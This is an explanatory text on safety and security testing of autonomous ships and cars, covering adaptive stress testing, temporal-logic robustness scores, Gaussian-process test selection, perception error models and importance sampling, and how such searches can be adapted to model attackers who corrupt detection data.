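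The agent steered the other boats and controlled the noise in the positions that the planner received. In the grey-box version, it could read the simulator's state and set each disturbance directly. In the black-box version, it could only choose the seed for the simulator's random numbers, from which the simulator worked out the disturbances. In 50,000 runs per version with a fast-moving boat, the grey-box search produced 4,493 failures (about 9%) and the black-box search produced 4,035 (about 8.1%). Vatle and colleagues conclude that the black-box version is good enough to recommend because it requires much less knowledge of the simulator.

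At first, most failures were boats ramming the ferry while it lay still. Vatle and colleagues decided that these were not the planner's fault, so they counted a failure only if the ferry was moving. The ferry failed if it entered a zone around the other boat, even if the two did not touch. The zone extended 32.5 m ahead of the other boat and 22.5 m in the other directions, which allowed for the size of both vessels and a safety margin.

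The percentages are not accident rates, mainly because the agent was trying to cause failures and got better at it with practice. The counts do not weight each failure by its natural probability, and the agent may have caused many of the failures in similar ways. Vatle and colleagues note that the other boats often behaved irrationally. In one run, a boat heading west at several times the ferry's speed turned south towards the ferry seven seconds before the collision.

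Another failure is more informative about the ferry. The ferry was passing between two boats and planned to go behind one of them, based on an update at 52 seconds. That boat then changed course quickly, and the collision happened at 55.6 seconds, just before the next update was due. A developer could test whether more frequent updates would have helped, which is a better use of the results than comparing 8.1% with 9%.

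### Scoring how close a run came to failure

A search works better with a score than with a plain pass or fail. Signal temporal logic provides one by turning a requirement about events over time into a formula. For example, "own ship always stays at least 300 m from the target" becomes:

□(d ≥ 300)

The square means "always", and d is the distance in metres. The formula's robustness is the smallest value of d − 300 during the run. For a ship that turns at 0.2° per second, the earlier calculations gave clearances of 885, 265 and 70 m in the example encounter, depending on when the turn began. The robustness values are 585, −35 and −230. The last two runs would get the same result in a pass-or-fail test.

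The logic can also express parts of the COLREGs. Its "until" operator suits Rule 17, the stand-on rule, but someone still has to define numerically when the duty to hold course ends.

Torben's *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* combines such scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses the encounters already tested to predict the robustness of untested ones and how uncertain each prediction is. The next test can then be an encounter with a low predicted score or high uncertainty. For instance, if a crossing at 40° scores 20 and one at 50° scores −10, an untested crossing at 45° is worth testing before one at 120° that resembles many safe runs.

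The case study tested whether collision avoidance on a small high-speed vessel met requirements to keep a safe distance, complete the mission and follow the COLREGs. Torben reports that the method finished in a feasible time and found failures that would have been hard to find with manual or brute-force testing. Gaussian processes work best when a few numbers describe each test, such as angle, speed and distance. Adaptive stress testing is better suited to searches that have to make a new decision every few seconds.

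### Searching for dangerous detection errors

These ship studies mainly vary the traffic. To study attacks on object detection, engineers could keep the traffic fixed and let the agent change the data between the detector and the tracker. At each step, the agent would choose among the five error types, such as dropping a detection or moving a box by a few pixels. The rest of the method could stay the same.

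The ferry tests partly cover this, because the agent controlled the noise in the positions sent to the planner. But Vatle and colleagues do not report how many failures depended on that noise, and the agent could not hide a boat or add a false one.

Innes and Ramamoorthy simulated a car following another at 70 km/h. The car in front braked hard, and the detector had to detect it in time. Simulated images differ too much from real ones to test a detector reliably, so they replaced the detector with a perception error model. This small neural network predicts how likely the real detector, a version of YOLOv3, is to detect a vehicle, given the vehicle's type, position and rotation, and how much of it is hidden. They trained the model on the detector's results for 37,498 objects in real traffic images.

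In 10,000 runs with natural errors, the car never crashed. Innes and Ramamoorthy then ran a search in ten stages of 100 runs. After each stage, they raised the probability of the kinds of missed detections that had brought the cars closest together. In the final 100 runs, the car crashed 52 times. The search had barely changed the chance of detection at safe distances and lowered it only where failing to brake would cause a crash. The stop-sign attacks similarly became effective when researchers redesigned them for the critical distance.

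To turn these forced crashes into a natural probability, they used importance sampling:

P_fail ≈ (1/N) Σ 1{run i fails} × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here, N is the number of runs, and q is the probability of the errors under the search. If the search makes a sequence a million times more common than it is naturally, each crash with that sequence counts as a millionth of a crash. The estimate was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ crashes per run.

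This only works if the search finds plausible errors. When Innes and Ramamoorthy made the detector miss at random half the time, 77 of 100 runs ended in a crash, but the estimated probability of a crash was about 10⁻⁴⁸ because nearly all of those crashes involved sequences of errors that would practically never occur.

Even 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is hard to believe as a real crash rate, because the model covers only missed detections and treats misses in different images as independent once the vehicle's type, position and visibility are known. Suppose a detector misses 1% of images and a crash requires 20 misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability for any given 20 images is 10⁻⁴⁰. If each miss has a 95% chance of continuing into the next image, as with a drop of water on the lens, the probability is 0.01 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 1 in 265. Even with an excellent search, a wrong error model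 can put the estimate off by dozens of orders of magnitude.

### An attacker ignores the natural probabilities

The main objection to using adaptive stress testing for security is that it prioritizes failures that are likely to happen by accident, while an attacker chooses errors for their effect. In the earlier example with three failing sequences, an attacker who can produce the one-in-a-billion sequence at will has no reason to use the others.

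The reward can be badly misleading, as the example encounter shows. Suppose the detector reports every 2.5 seconds, misses 1% of ships and has random position errors with a standard deviation of 20 m. Own ship's planner has a 300 m margin, and the data must be wrong for about 300 seconds, or 120 reports, before a turn comes too late. Compared with 120 perfect reports, missing the target every time reduces the agent's reward by about 550 points of log-probability. A false drift of 1 m/s reduces it by about 4,560, because the later errors are far larger than natural noise would produce.

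The search would therefore be strongly biased toward the missed target. An attacker who controls the images can produce either error, and might well choose the drift, because it leaves a normal-looking track on the operator's screen.

Changing the goal solves much of this problem. Lee and colleagues note that falsification usually looks for the failure with the lowest robustness, whatever its probability. For an attack, engineers can combine that goal with a limit on what the attacker is able to do:

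x* = arg min ρ(f(x)), subject to x ∈ A

ρ is the robustness, and A is the set of errors that the attacker's access allows. For a printed pattern, A might contain only missed targets and wrong labels at short range. For someone who controls the image stream, it would contain almost any error in the camera's detections, but the radar's would remain correct.

Plausibility still matters in this search because a capable attacker would avoid errors that the vessel's own checks would catch. For example, a position that jumps by 500 m falls outside the tracker's gate or sets off an alarm. The agent should therefore lose points for such errors, rather than for errors that are rare in nature.

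Developers can use this kind of search to look for the smallest error that causes a collision. In the example encounter, a planner with a 300 m margin fails at a velocity error of about 1 m/s, and one with a margin of one nautical mile fails at about 4.7 m/s. Developers can compare two designs this way without guessing any probabilities. They cannot use the search to estimate how often attacks will succeed, because nobody knows how often attackers will try.

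If the search finds no collision, the vessel may be safe, but the agent may also have learned badly or had an impossible task. In two of the NTNU situations, for example, the target ships could not reach own ship. Engineers can check the search by adding a known weakness, such as a planner that responds to only one ship at a time, and seeing whether the agent finds it.
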